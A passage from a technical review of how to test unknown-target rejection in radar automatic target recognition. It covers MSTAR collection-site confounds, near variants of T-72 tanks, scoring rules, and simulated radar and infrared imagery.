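ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change split. The training scenes are sandstone and bare soil, and the test scenes are factory, city and woodland. Shaya ran the same controls on this split.

| Input | New chips from the training scenes | Chips from the new scenes |
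|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On the new scenes the network did better without the background than with it. Ground that had helped now pointed to the wrong vehicles.

Pretraining on radar images may not make a network rely more on the vehicle. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had been pretrained on about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. With the vehicle removed, it was 5.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR, although the two networks had about the same accuracy on full chips. On the new scenes, SARATR-X reached only 16.8 percent with full chips and 26.1 percent with the target alone. Shaya suggests that a network learns a great deal about terrain texture by filling in hidden patches, but has not tested this. The comparison covers one radar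 network with one training recipe.

These experiments all measure naming, but they also matter for rejection because a novelty score usually comes from the same network. If half of what the network responds to is ground, unfamiliar ground can raise the novelty score of any vehicle on it.

### MSTAR's two collections

Whether this affects a particular test depends on where each vehicle was imaged. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross list every vehicle in the public MSTAR release by collection in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. AdaptSAPS is a package of exercises, posted in August 2003, for recognizers that keep learning while in use. The first collection took place near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995, and the second at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, both with the same Sandia radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic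 Target Recognition* gives the same two sites, based on the image headers.

| Collection | Types in MSTAR's standard test |
|---|---|
| Huntsville, 1995 | BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70, T-72 |
| Eglin, 1996 | 2S1, BRDM-2, D7, T-62, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4 |

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* withholds the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72 in its fixed split. The radar images of all three were taken at Huntsville, Alabama, while those of six of the seven library types, all but the BTR-60, were taken at Eglin. The unknown vehicles in this test are therefore almost the same group as the vehicles imaged in Alabama.

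Imagine a detector that cannot see vehicles at all and only senses the site, giving every Huntsville chip a high novelty score and every Eglin chip a low one. It would reject all 587 chips of the withheld types. It would also reject the 195 BTR-60 chips among the 1,838 library chips, for a false rejection rate of 10.6 percent. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

1,643 / 1,838 + ½ × 195 / 1,838 = 0.947

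A recognizer that used this detector and named every accepted vehicle correctly would handle 2,230 of the 2,425 test chips correctly, or 92 percent. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* reports an accuracy of 89 percent for its best method on this split. That method may not use the ground, but an accuracy of 89 percent here does not prove that a recognizer can tell an unfamiliar vehicle from a familiar one.

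Wise and colleagues wrote that they "assumed that the Collection is not a significant operating condition" and ignored it when dividing the data. They asked users not to exploit the site, time, latitude or longitude in the image headers, but a network can infer much of this information from the pixels. Their own exercises have a version of this problem. The ZIL-131, the D7 and an artificial test object called SLICY, which serve as confusers, all come from Eglin, while the chips of empty ground all come from Huntsville.

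*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model*, from 2026, is more cautious and warns that combining the two collections may skew results. It also reports that the BMP-2 and BTR-70 data came without JPEG images, so the researchers generated them with the Air Force's conversion program, while most other types already had JPEGs. If two batches of files are processed even slightly differently, a network may learn to tell the batches apart. Chip sizes in the public release also vary, from 54 × 54 to 192 × 193 pixels, so stretching all the chips to one size, instead of cropping them, enlarges some vehicles more than others.

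### One familiar vehicle can reverse the effect

The BTR-60 is the only library vehicle from Huntsville, so a network may learn in training to associate Huntsville ground with the BTR-60. It may then confidently label a withheld T-72 on similar ground as a BTR-60, which would lower the unknown detection rate and make the recognizer look worse than it is.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* contains a hint of this. In its baseline, a plain network, the withheld types overlapped with two library types, the 2S1 and the BTR-60. A shared site could explain the overlap with the BTR-60, but not with the 2S1, which was imaged at Eglin. The BTR-60 also resembles the BTR-70, so similarity between vehicles may explain the overlap just as well.

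Better evidence comes from the experiment in which Shaya trained a network on forty ATRNet-STAR types but included images at the test angle for only thirty of them. Depression angle in this experiment corresponds to site in MSTAR. Each of the thirty types had 115 training chips at angle A and 115 at the test angle, B, while each of the other ten had 230 chips, all at A. Shaya repeated the experiment with each of four groups of ten as the types without images at B, so that the results could be compared with those of a network trained without any images at B.

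| Angles A → B | Accuracy when no type has images at B | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other thirty have them | Accuracy on those thirty | Missing-type chips given one of the thirty names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding images of thirty other types at the test angle, angle B, made the network worse at naming the ten missing types. It mistook them for one of the thirty more often as the gap between angles A and B grew. Shaya interprets this to mean that the network learns to treat the look of angle B as a sign that the vehicle is one of the thirty. The results varied considerably with which ten types were missing, with accuracy on them ranging from 2.7 to 13.1 percent at the 45° gap. The missing types were also not true unknowns, because the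 network had seen them at angle A.

If ground affects recognition the way angle does, its effect on an MSTAR test depends on whether the library includes a vehicle imaged at the same site as the withheld types. If it doesn't, no library label is associated with that site's ground, which probably makes the withheld vehicles easier to reject. If it does, the shared ground may lead the recognizer to label the withheld vehicles as that library vehicle. A tester could check this with little effort on the common split by removing the BTR-60 from the library, retraining, and measuring how the detection rate for the T-72 changes. The T-72 suits this check better than the BTR-70 because removing the BTR-60 also removes a close look-alike of the BTR-70.

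Choosing the withheld types at random reduces the problem. Of the 120 ways to withhold three of the ten types, 96 mix the sites, 20 take all three from Eglin, and only four, including the common split, take all three from Huntsville.

But backgrounds can still give the withheld vehicles away when all the unknowns come from Eglin. Each library vehicle stands on the same patch of grass in the training and test images, while a withheld vehicle stands on a patch absent from the training images, even if it is in the same field. The familiar ground could keep the library vehicles' novelty scores low, so that the withheld vehicles' scores are higher by comparison. To avoid this, testers need images of library vehicles on ground that was not in training, and MSTAR's standard test has none.

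### Three ways to check for a background clue

The simplest control is to erase the vehicles. For a rejection test, the tester blanks out a fixed square in every chip, trains a novelty detector on the library chips, then scores chips of both library and withheld types. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A value well above that shows that the ground alone can separate the groups, though the detector under test may still be relying on the vehicles. To check whether it is, the tester can blank out the ground instead, retrain and see how far the original AUROC drops.

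The next option is to swap backgrounds by pasting withheld vehicles onto the library's ground and library vehicles onto the withheld types' ground. If the novelty scores change with the ground, they depended on the ground rather than the vehicle. Shaya cites an MSTAR experiment by Geng, Xu and others (2023) in which naming accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent after they swapped the clutter in the test images.

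Backgrounds are harder to swap cleanly in radar images than in photographs, because some of the signal bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and no outline separates the two completely. The seam around a pasted vehicle may also look novel itself. A tester can allow for this by cutting out other vehicles, pasting each onto another patch of ground from the same site, and comparing the two sets of scores. The choice of ground is also limited. MSTAR's 100 public images of empty terrain all come from the Huntsville collection, so Eglin ground has to come from the edges of Eglin chips.

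Putting known and withheld types in both collections avoids all this cutting and pasting. Suppose one recognizer rejects unfamiliar vehicles and another rejects unfamiliar ground, and that both trained on Eglin vehicles only. Their rejection rates might look like this:

| Test chips | Rejects unfamiliar vehicles | Rejects unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| Library type at Eglin | 5% | 5% |
| Library type at Huntsville | 5% | 90% |
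| Withheld type at Eglin | 90% | 5% |
| Withheld type at Huntsville | 90% | 90% |

In these invented numbers, the two recognizers differ only in the middle rows, but the common MSTAR split consists almost entirely of cases like those in the top and bottom rows.

MSTAR can fill one of the middle rows at a time, because the T-72 is the only one of the ten types with vehicles in both collections. The public release has three T-72s from Huntsville, with 582 chips at 15°, and eight from Eglin, with 2,189. A tester could keep all eleven out of training, fix the threshold, and compare the unknown-detection rates at the two sites. The tester could instead put the Eglin T-72s in the library and count how often the recognizer rejects the Huntsville ones.

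Nobody seems to have published either comparison. Neither would be conclusive alone, because the T-72 versions also differ between the sites. Wise and colleagues mark all eight Eglin tanks as version variants and none of the Huntsville ones. However, the eight Eglin tanks share a site, so the spread in their detection rates roughly indicates how much the version matters. If the detection rates for the Huntsville tanks fell far outside that spread, the collection would be the more likely cause.

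A full version of the control needs several library types and several withheld types at both sites. ATRNet-STAR comes closer, since all forty of its types appear in the city, factory and sandstone scenes. A tester could train on library types in the sandstone scene and then test both groups in the factory scene, where the background would be new to the recognizer for both. Each type may still be associated with a particular parking spot within the factory, so the erased-vehicle check would still be worth running. The scores would probably be low. After training on sandstone and bare soil, Shaya's network classified only 23.9 percent of full factory chips correctly, and a recognizer that does this poorly on its own library will have trouble rejecting unknowns without also rejecting most library vehicles.

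Belloni and colleagues followed a similar rule in a small dataset they made with 1.5-meter scale models of the T-64, the T-72 and the BMP-1. They recorded the models in three periods, each with a different laboratory background, and never used the same period for both training and testing. Training a network with artificially shifted and noisier copies of the images raised its accuracy from 78.5 to 92.5 percent. On MSTAR, where the background carries over from training to testing, similar training raised accuracy only from 95.5 to 98.2 percent. The scale models' turret positions also changed between training and testing, so the background is not the only difference.

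### Whether cutting out or varying the background is enough

Developers can reply that they already deal with this by cutting the vehicle out of the image before classifying it (segmentation), or by altering the background during training until it no longer indicates the vehicle's type.

In Shaya's tests on familiar scenes, segmenting images to keep just the target lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 on ATRNet-STAR. On new scenes it raised accuracy by 8 points, but only to 30.8 percent, compared with 94.7 percent on the training scenes. So most of the accuracy drop from a change of scene remained after Shaya had removed the outer background.

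That is not quite a fair test of segmentation, because Shaya's square still contains a lot of ground. On ATRNet-STAR the square is 80 × 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 × 45 pixels, less than a third of the area. A tighter crop might help more. Shaya also cites Heiligers and Huizing (2018), who reached 97.2 percent on MSTAR with the segmented target alone, but their test did not change the scene.

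A public set called SARbake provides tight outlines for MSTAR. Li and colleagues explain that SARbake derives them from 3D models of the vehicles, and that some do not match the actual radar image. A more basic problem for an unknown-target test is that drawing such an outline requires knowing which vehicle is in the image and having a model of it. A fielded recognizer facing an unknown vehicle has neither, and must find the outline from the image. If testers supply SARbake outlines, they give the recognizer help it won't have in the field.

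The evidence on altering the background is mixed. Li and colleagues suspected that networks were exploiting the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(mean vehicle pixel / mean ground pixel)

In MSTAR, the signal-to-clutter ratio differs between vehicle types but stays nearly the same from training to test. Li and colleagues rescaled the ground in each image so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every vehicle type. Clutter then contributed less to the networks' scores, which confirms that they had partly relied on its brightness. The networks with the most parameters still relied on clutter, however. Rescaling changes the brightness of the grass but not its texture, which a large network can memorize.

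Pasting vehicles onto other ground also changes the texture. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) bases its augmentation on segmented images and uses MSTAR's empty-terrain scenes to assess how well the method limits the influence of clutter. Shaya lists pasting among several remedies to compare in later work, based on whether they still work when the scene changes.

One result favors the developers. Heat maps in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* show the plain network responding to the background and the new method concentrating on the vehicle. The new method is also more accurate on the common split, at 89 percent against 70. If the background gave the withheld vehicles away, a network that responds to it less would probably do worse. But the heat maps cover only a few images, and the paper has no rejection scores for chips with the ground or the vehicle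 blanked out.

The other results for segmentation and altered backgrounds concern naming accuracy or the share of a score due to clutter. The effect of these methods on rejection is harder to predict. Removing unfamiliar ground will lower the unknown detection rate if the ground was exposing the withheld vehicles, and raise it if the ground was making them look like the BTR-60. Wet paint, ground reflections or a change in image processing can also alter the pixels inside the vehicle's outline, so a developer who segments the images still has to repeat the rejection test on vehicles from both sites.

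## Near variants of known vehicles

A T-72 is an unknown target if the library contains no T-72, but the right answer is less obvious if the library contains one and the test includes another with extra fuel barrels and added armor. Such near variants are worth testing because rejection usually works worst on objects that resemble those in the library, a pattern that *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports for image classifiers in general. Before scoring a near variant, testers have to decide whether it should get the library name or "unknown".

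### MSTAR's eleven T-72s

Suppose that the only T-72 in the library is the MSTAR tank with serial number 132. A near variant can then be:

- another vehicle of the same type and version, such as tank S7, which almost any user would want the recognizer to call a T-72
- a new version or fit of the type, such as tank A32, a T-72AV with fuel barrels and reactive armor (explosive blocks that disrupt an incoming warhead), where the right answer depends on what the label is for
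- a related type, such as the T-62, which is "unknown" if the labels are types but correctly a "tank" one level up

Such changes can alter a radar image considerably. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) list removable parts such as fuel tanks and moving parts such as turrets and doors among the reasons a vehicle's radar signature varies. Wise and colleagues record the version and equipment of every T-72 in the public MSTAR release.

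| Serial numbers | Version | Equipment noted | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132, S7 | T-72 | none | Huntsville |
| 812 | T-72 | fuel barrels | Huntsville |
| A07, A10 | T-72M | none | Eglin |
| A04 | T-72M | fuel barrels | Eglin |
| A05 | T-72M1 | none | Eglin |
| A62, A63 | T-72B | fuel barrels | Eglin |
| A64 | T-72BE | none | Eglin |
| A32 | T-72AV | fuel barrels, reactive armor | Eglin |

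Researchers still run "version variant" trials on the BMP-2 and the T-72, as in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). In the most cited form, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, developers train on one BMP-2, T-72 number 132, the BTR-60 and the T-62, and the variants in the test are two other BMP-2s and the T-72s 812 and S7. Despite the trial's name, Wise and colleagues mark none of those four vehicles as a version variant. They note fuel barrels on 812 and nothing unusual on the others. Camus and colleagues mention slight differences in equipment, such as side skirts, but the trial mostly measures whether a network recognizes another vehicle of the same type, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle a T-72AV.

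The eight Eglin tanks would make a better test, because a tester can change the version without changing the collection. With A07 in the library and the threshold fixed, the tester would compare the rejection rates for A10, A04, A05 and A32. The rate for A10 shows how often the recognizer rejects a T-72M just because it is a different tank on a different patch of grass. A higher rate for A04 would suggest that the fuel barrels cause some rejections, and a still higher rate for A32 would suggest that the reactive armor or the version does too. There are only one or two tanks of each kind, so a small difference could still come from differences between individual vehicles.

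### The same output under two scoring rules

Whether a recognizer should label A32 "T-72" or "unknown" depends on how its users will use the label. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, distinguish classification, which separates tanks from trucks, from identification, which determines the kind of tank. An analyst counting T-72s wants A32 in the count, so "unknown" is a mistake. The label "T-72" is not enough for someone choosing a weapon against A32, who may need to know about its reactive armor, or for an intelligence officer looking for new equipment, who wants the recognizer to flag it.

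| Output for A32, with only tank 132 in the library | Rule 1: every T-72 keeps its type name | Rule 2: versions outside the library are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "T-72" | success | error (accepted unknown) |
| "Unknown" | error (false rejection) | success |
| "T-62" | error | error |

Even without rejection, the choice of labels can change a score. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that networks trained on simulated images identified the vehicle type correctly in 87.91 percent of MSTAR test images. Counting the T-62 and the T-72 as a single class, "main battle tanks", raised accuracy to 92.14 percent and removed about a third of the errors, although the networks' outputs were the same.

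A 2001 experiment shows how much more the rule matters when a recognizer can return "unknown". In Bhanu and Jones's *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, the recognizer stored data on one vehicle of each of four types, including T-72 number 132. It compared the brightest points in an image with the stored ones, and each match added votes for a vehicle type seen from a particular direction. If no candidate reached 1,100 votes, it returned "unknown". The test used two other T-72s (812 and S7), two other BMP-2s, and a BRDM-2 scout car as the unknown.

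| Test vehicles | Images | Right type | Wrong type | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 variants | 197 | 143 | 4 | 50 |
| BMP-2 variants | 218 | 179 | 7 | 32 |
| BRDM-2 | 246 | – | 68 | 178 |

Bhanu and Jones expected the recognizer to label variants by their vehicle type, and by that rule it handled 73 percent of the T-72 images correctly. If it should instead reject every configuration outside its library, the figure is 25 percent. The unknown detection rate is 72 percent when the BRDM-2 is the only unknown, but 39 percent (260 of 661) when the variants also count as unknowns.

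A tester could also count a rejection as correct when the recognizer would otherwise have misnamed the image. *TrustLoRA* (2025) calls this failure detection, in which the system should accept only library objects that it names correctly and reject everything else. Rejecting an altered T-72 is then a success if the recognizer would have called it a BMP-2, and an error if it would have called it a T-72. With rejection turned off, Bhanu and Jones's recognizer named roughly 92 to 94 percent of the variant images correctly. So of the 82 variant images it rejected, it would have named about 60 to 70 correctly.

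Wise and colleagues apply a coarser rule in AdaptSAPS, where the recognizer outputs only "target" or "no target". It starts with 72 images of tank 132 and 72 of empty ground. Every T-72 counts as a target, as do the T-62, the BMP-2 and the BTR-60, while the ZIL-131 truck is a confuser. Accepting a T-62 because it looks like tank 132 is therefore correct. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* uses a split that includes the T-62 in the library and withholds the T-72, so a recognizer that accepts a T-72 because it looks like a T-62 makes an error.

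Researchers outside the military field also disagree about whether an altered object counts as unknown. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some hold that a classifier should cope with any change that leaves the class the same, and that only new classes should count as unknown. The paper argues that some changes make the classification task ill-posed, so a detector should flag them. It acknowledges that no universal definition separates these changes from harmless ones, so it states in advance which changes its detectors should catch.

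Military testers can do the same by writing down the right answer for every vehicle, by serial number, before they see any output. Otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the better score. They should also check the list against the data. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's summary of the version-variant trial lists serial number 812 as a BMP-2, but their own table of serial numbers lists it as a T-72. A tester who copied the summary would mark every correct "T-72" answer for that tank as an error.

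Another option is to leave out the disputed objects. Inkawhich removed the tank and bulldozer classes from a set of simulated unknowns because MSTAR also contains tanks and a bulldozer, which made it unclear whether those classes counted as known or unknown. Removing them keeps the score unambiguous but probably excludes some of the unknowns that are hardest to reject.

### BTRs, armed trucks and tanks used by both sides

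The BTR-60 and the BTR-70 are both eight-wheeled Soviet personnel carriers. Whether a BTR-70 is unknown to a library that contains only the BTR-60 depends on whether anyone would act differently on the two names. If a commander uses the label only to learn that infantry carriers are approaching, the tester can use a single "BTR" class, and rejecting the BTR-70 is an error. If analysts use the labels to work out which unit is present, and the units have different carriers, accepting the BTR-70 as a BTR-60 could mislead them. The common MSTAR split treats the BTR-70 as unknown, which suits only the second use.

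A civilian truck carrying a weapon is harder, because its type and its role call for different labels. If a crew bolts an anti-aircraft gun to the bed of a ZIL-131, the vehicle is still a ZIL-131, which the AdaptSAPS list treats as a confuser that the recognizer should reject. A recognizer that rejects it would be scored as correct despite missing a weapon. If the ZIL-131 is in the library as a named type, "ZIL-131" is correct but leaves out the gun. Relabeling the truck after the test would not help, since the recognizer never had a way to report a weapon. The tester has to record type and role separately, and needs images of the same truck with and without the gun to see whether the recognizer responds to the difference. Armed forces make many such modifications in wartime.

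A rejection rule cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones when both sides use the same type. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72s, and a radar image does not show painted markings. If the library label means "enemy T-72", a friendly T-72 of the same version produces the same kind of image, and no novelty score computed from that image can separate the two better than chance. One side's tanks may carry distinctive armor, but a recognizer that relies on the armor will be wrong about any captured tank. A tester should therefore score "T-72" as correct for either side's tank and leave ownership to be determined from other information, such as the vehicle's position or radio signals.

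### Adjacent unknowns

Work on photographs indicates how hard it is to reject objects that share most of their features with the library. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call these adjacent unknowns. They took datasets with closely related classes and withheld a random quarter of the classes, using three different splits. MSTAR tests also withhold classes at random, but their classes are much less alike. In the face dataset, for instance, the classes are facial expressions, so the same person can appear with both a known and an unknown expression.

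The set of cars is the closest parallel to military variants, with 196 classes defined by make, model and year. An ordinary classifier trained with labels, which used its largest softmax probability to judge familiarity, had the following results:

| Photographs | AUROC | Unknowns detected when 5% of known objects are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.708 | 12% |
| Cars | 0.692 | 11% |
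| Food | 0.788 | 19% |

Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues trained without class labels did little better than guessing on cars, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.54. One method that used a network pretrained on captioned pictures reached 0.811 and detected 43 percent of the unknowns. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, which contains many cars captioned with their make and model. Many of the "unknown" cars were therefore probably named in that data.

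A detector can provably fail completely. Suppose an image contains two independent kinds of information, x₁ and x₂, and the training task requires only x₁. If a network keeps only what the task requires, its internal representation z contains no information about x₂, or I(x₂; z) = 0. If known and unknown classes differ only in x₂, no novelty score computed from z can tell them apart.

The theorem is about networks trained without class labels, but its reasoning also suggests a risk for a recognizer trained to give every T-72 the same label. Such training does not reward it for preserving the details that distinguish a T-72AV from a T-72M. Real networks usually keep more information than they need, so they will rarely lose these details entirely.

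For radar, *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* has one of the few tests that include both version variants and unknown types. With the largest training sets, the results for its six known and four unknown types were:

| Test condition | True-positive rate (known types) | False-positive rate (unknown types accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.87% | 0.39% |
| Version variants | 94.63% | 0.88% |
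| Changed depression angle | 97.04% | 7.99% |

The variants lowered the true-positive rate by about three points and barely affected rejection, whereas a new depression angle caused far more unknowns to be accepted as known. With the smallest training sets, the true-positive rate was about 90 percent with or without variants. But the paper does not list which variants it used. If they were the usual BMP-2s and Huntsville T-72s, the test included no new version, according to Wise and colleagues. The paper also scored variants as known throughout, so it cannot show whether the method would detect reactive armor.

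### Tolerating variants can mean accepting related types

A developer who wants the recognizer to identify every version of the T-72 as a T-72 can train it on many versions or raise its rejection threshold. Either change may also make it more likely to accept a T-62 as a T-72. Suppose that novelty scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for the T-72s in the library, 1 for new T-72 versions and 2 for T-62s. A threshold that rejects 5 percent of the library T-72s also rejects 26 percent of the new versions and 64 percent of the T-62s. Raising the threshold until it rejects only 5 percent of the new versions reduces the share of T-62s rejected to 26 percent.

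Training on more versions might avoid that drop in detection. If it moves the new versions to 0 and leaves the T-62s at 2, the recognizer becomes more tolerant of new versions, and the original threshold still detects 64 percent of T-62s. If the T-62s move just as far, to 1, detection falls to 26 percent, the same as with the looser threshold. The result depends on whether the features that the network learns to ignore are also the ones that separate the two tanks.

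Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, give some idea of how serious the problem can be. They trained classifiers on 50 classes from a set of aircraft photographs and used 50 closely related classes as unknowns. They counted how many unknowns the system accepted as known, out of those the classifier had assigned to a known class with at least 90 percent confidence. All four methods below use the same pretrained network.

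| Rejection method | Known aircraft rejected | Confidently named unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (combines all the raw scores) | 22% | 98% |
| Largest softmax probability | 48% | 87% |
| EGUR-A, Chen and colleagues' method | 70% | 7% |
| ViM (distance from the overall pattern of the training data) | 84% | 3% |

EGUR-A checks whether an image has enough support from the class that the classifier proposes. Among other things, it measures how close the image is to that class's training images and whether a rival class fits about as well. If the classifier proposed T-72, the image would have to resemble the T-72s in the library, not just look more like a T-72 than like anything else. This check makes sense for near variants, but here the method rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft. The four methods differ in more than their strictness, so the table does not show a single trade-off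 curve. Still, none of them both kept most of the known aircraft and caught most of the confidently named unknowns.

Chen and colleagues also found that a better network can make this problem worse. With the softmax score, replacing an older pretrained network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft accepted under the right name from 10 to 50 percent. It also raised the share of confidently named unknowns accepted from 48 to 87 percent. The older network accepted so few known aircraft correctly that it was barely usable, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The second figure also excludes unknowns named with less confidence, so overall rejection may have improved. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* reports the opposite tendency on MSTAR, where methods that named known types more accurately also tended to do better on the open-set test. However,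 its library vehicles were the same individuals in training and testing, so a method could name them accurately without tolerating variants.

The trade-off also appears when developers train a recognizer to reject unknown targets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions for unrelated images. On small photographs, this improved detection of most new classes but could significantly reduce accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed. A recognizer trained this way might reject T-62s more reliably but also fail to recognize some altered T-72s.

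Radar researchers recognized the conflict two decades ago. In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) tested eight target types with variants against four confusers, and they describe this as the first such test at that size. In *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2005) used three types with variants and two confusers. A MINACE filter is a template that developers compute from several views of one vehicle. The recognizer compares it with the image at every position and looks for a strong match. In *Automated synthesis of distortion-invariant filters*, Casasent and Patnaik (2006) state that one setting, called c, controls the trade-off between tolerating distortion and rejecting confusers.

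The 2005 test used confuser and clutter images to choose c. The 2006 version and the ten-class test in Patnaik and Casasent (2007), *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, chose it without them. This procedure is more realistic, and Casasent and Patnaik report that it achieved good recognition and good rejection, which suggests that a well-chosen setting can keep the loss in performance acceptable.

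Giving more weight to distinctive features does not necessarily help a recognizer tell known vehicles from lookalikes. Bhanu and Jones (2001) gave extra votes to the features that were rarest among the stored vehicles. This made recognition worse over most of the range of thresholds, because new equipment and confusers also produce unusual features, which then counted for more. Reducing the weight of the most common features worked better.

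None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on more variants. MSTAR has the data to do so because the T-62 and eight of the T-72s were all imaged at Eglin. A tester could train on one, two, four and then seven of those T-72s, keeping the total number of T-72 images constant. Each time, the tester would set the threshold to reject 5 percent of the library images held back from training, then measure how much more often the recognizer accepts the eighth T-72 and how much less often it rejects the T-62, which is left out of the library. Repeating this with each of the eight T-72s held out in turn would keep one unusual vehicle from skewing the result.

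## Rendered and synthetic novel objects

Testers can withhold a vehicle type or test a near variant only if somebody has already measured the vehicle. They cannot measure a prototype that exists only as drawings, or an enemy vehicle they cannot get hold of. Even when the vehicle is available, flying a radar over it is expensive. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* suggests that this cost is the main reason researchers still relied on MSTAR after more than 20 years. A tester with a 3D model of the vehicle can instead compute the image the sensor would record.

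Simulating the images now takes little computing time. In 2022, simulating ten vehicles from 2,160 viewpoints each for *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* took two weeks on two ordinary computers. In 2026, Camus and colleagues produced the same number of images in about seven minutes, using one graphics card and a simulator called Salsa. Simulating another vehicle would take less than a minute, so most of the work is now finding or building its 3D model.

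### From a 3D model to a radar image

A typical simulator of this kind works in five steps.

1. Geometry: The operator loads the vehicle as a mesh of small flat facets and sets the position of the turret, gun and hatches. The radar wavelength is about 3 centimeters, so even small fittings affect the image.
2. Materials: The operator assigns each facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects microwaves.
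3. Rays: The program sends rays from the radar's direction and follows them as they bounce between surfaces, often up to five times. Two plates at a right angle send rays straight back and produce a bright point.
4. Position: The program places each echo by its distance from the radar and its position along the flight path. Raised parts are closer to the radar than the ground below them, so they appear shifted toward it by height × tan(depression angle). At 15°, a point 2 meters up shifts by 0.54 meters, almost twice MSTAR's resolution.
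5. Sensor: The program blurs the echoes as the real radar would and adds electronic noise.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SynSAR*, write the resulting image as a sum:

s(r) = Σ Aₙ h(r − rₙ) + Σ aₘ h(r − rₘ) + w(r)

Here s(r) is the image at position r, h is the blur the radar gives to a single point, and w is noise. Each Aₙ is an echo from a surface the rays hit. Each aₘ is an echo from details too small to model, such as pebbles or blades of grass, and the program draws it at random with the right average power. Every echo has a phase as well as a strength, so neighboring echoes can reinforce or cancel each other, which produces speckle. Song and colleagues simulate whole landscapes, but the same sum describes a single tank.

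Camus and colleagues trained recognizers on simulated images and tested them on measured MSTAR images to see how much the simulation's detail matters. Accuracy was 85 percent with one ray per square centimeter, and a hundred times as many rays did not improve it. With one ray per tenth of a square meter, it was 42 percent. Accuracy also depended on the simulated ground. It was 77.9 percent when the simulator left out bounces between vehicle and ground, 79.4 percent with perfectly flat ground and 86.4 percent with moderately rough soil. These figures are for naming vehicles, but a recognizer that rejects unknown objects might also reject a simulated vehicle because its ground echoes are missing or too regular.

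To show the vehicle in a real scene, the tester inserts it into a measured image of empty ground. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) first cut the vehicle's radar shadow out of the ground image. They add noise, blur the edge of the hole with the sensor's response and put the resulting shadow back into the scene. Then they add the vehicle's echoes and compress the brightness range. Testers need the checks for background clues here too.

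### Optical and infrared images

To make an optical image, the program traces light instead of microwaves, and the operator specifies paint, sunlight, shadows and a camera lens. The SAMPLE article proposes using the free program Blender to make camera images from the existing SAMPLE vehicle models. Song and colleagues already compute a radar image and an optical image from the same 3D scene. Testers could use such pairs to show an invented vehicle to a recognizer that uses both sensors.

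Infrared cameras mostly record heat, so the program also needs a temperature for every surface. The radiation leaving a surface is approximately

L = ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L_surroundings

where B(T) is the radiation of an ideal emitter at temperature T and ε, the emissivity, is the fraction of it that the real surface emits. The second term is reflected radiation from the sky and ground. Temperature depends on the weather and on how long the engine has been running, so the same tank can look very different an hour later. For a vehicle that nobody has examined, the tester has to guess where the engine and exhaust are and how they warm the hull. An infrared image of an unknown vehicle can therefore be wrong even if its shape is right.

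*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) found that simulated drones were about as varied in structure as real ones, but remained clearly separate from real infrared images in a network's internal representation. When birds were added as distractors, infrared images of birds shifted the data only a little, while visible-light images moved it further from real thermal images. A test that takes its confusers from another kind of camera may therefore measure whether the recognizer can detect the change of camera rather than the unfamiliar object.

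### Real vehicles, invented vehicles, test objects and generated images

A rendered copy of a real vehicle, such as a foreign tank missing from the library, can indicate whether the recognizer would reject that type. Testers can check the result if they later get a measured image. Until then, the result is only as reliable as the 3D model, which may be based on a few photographs.

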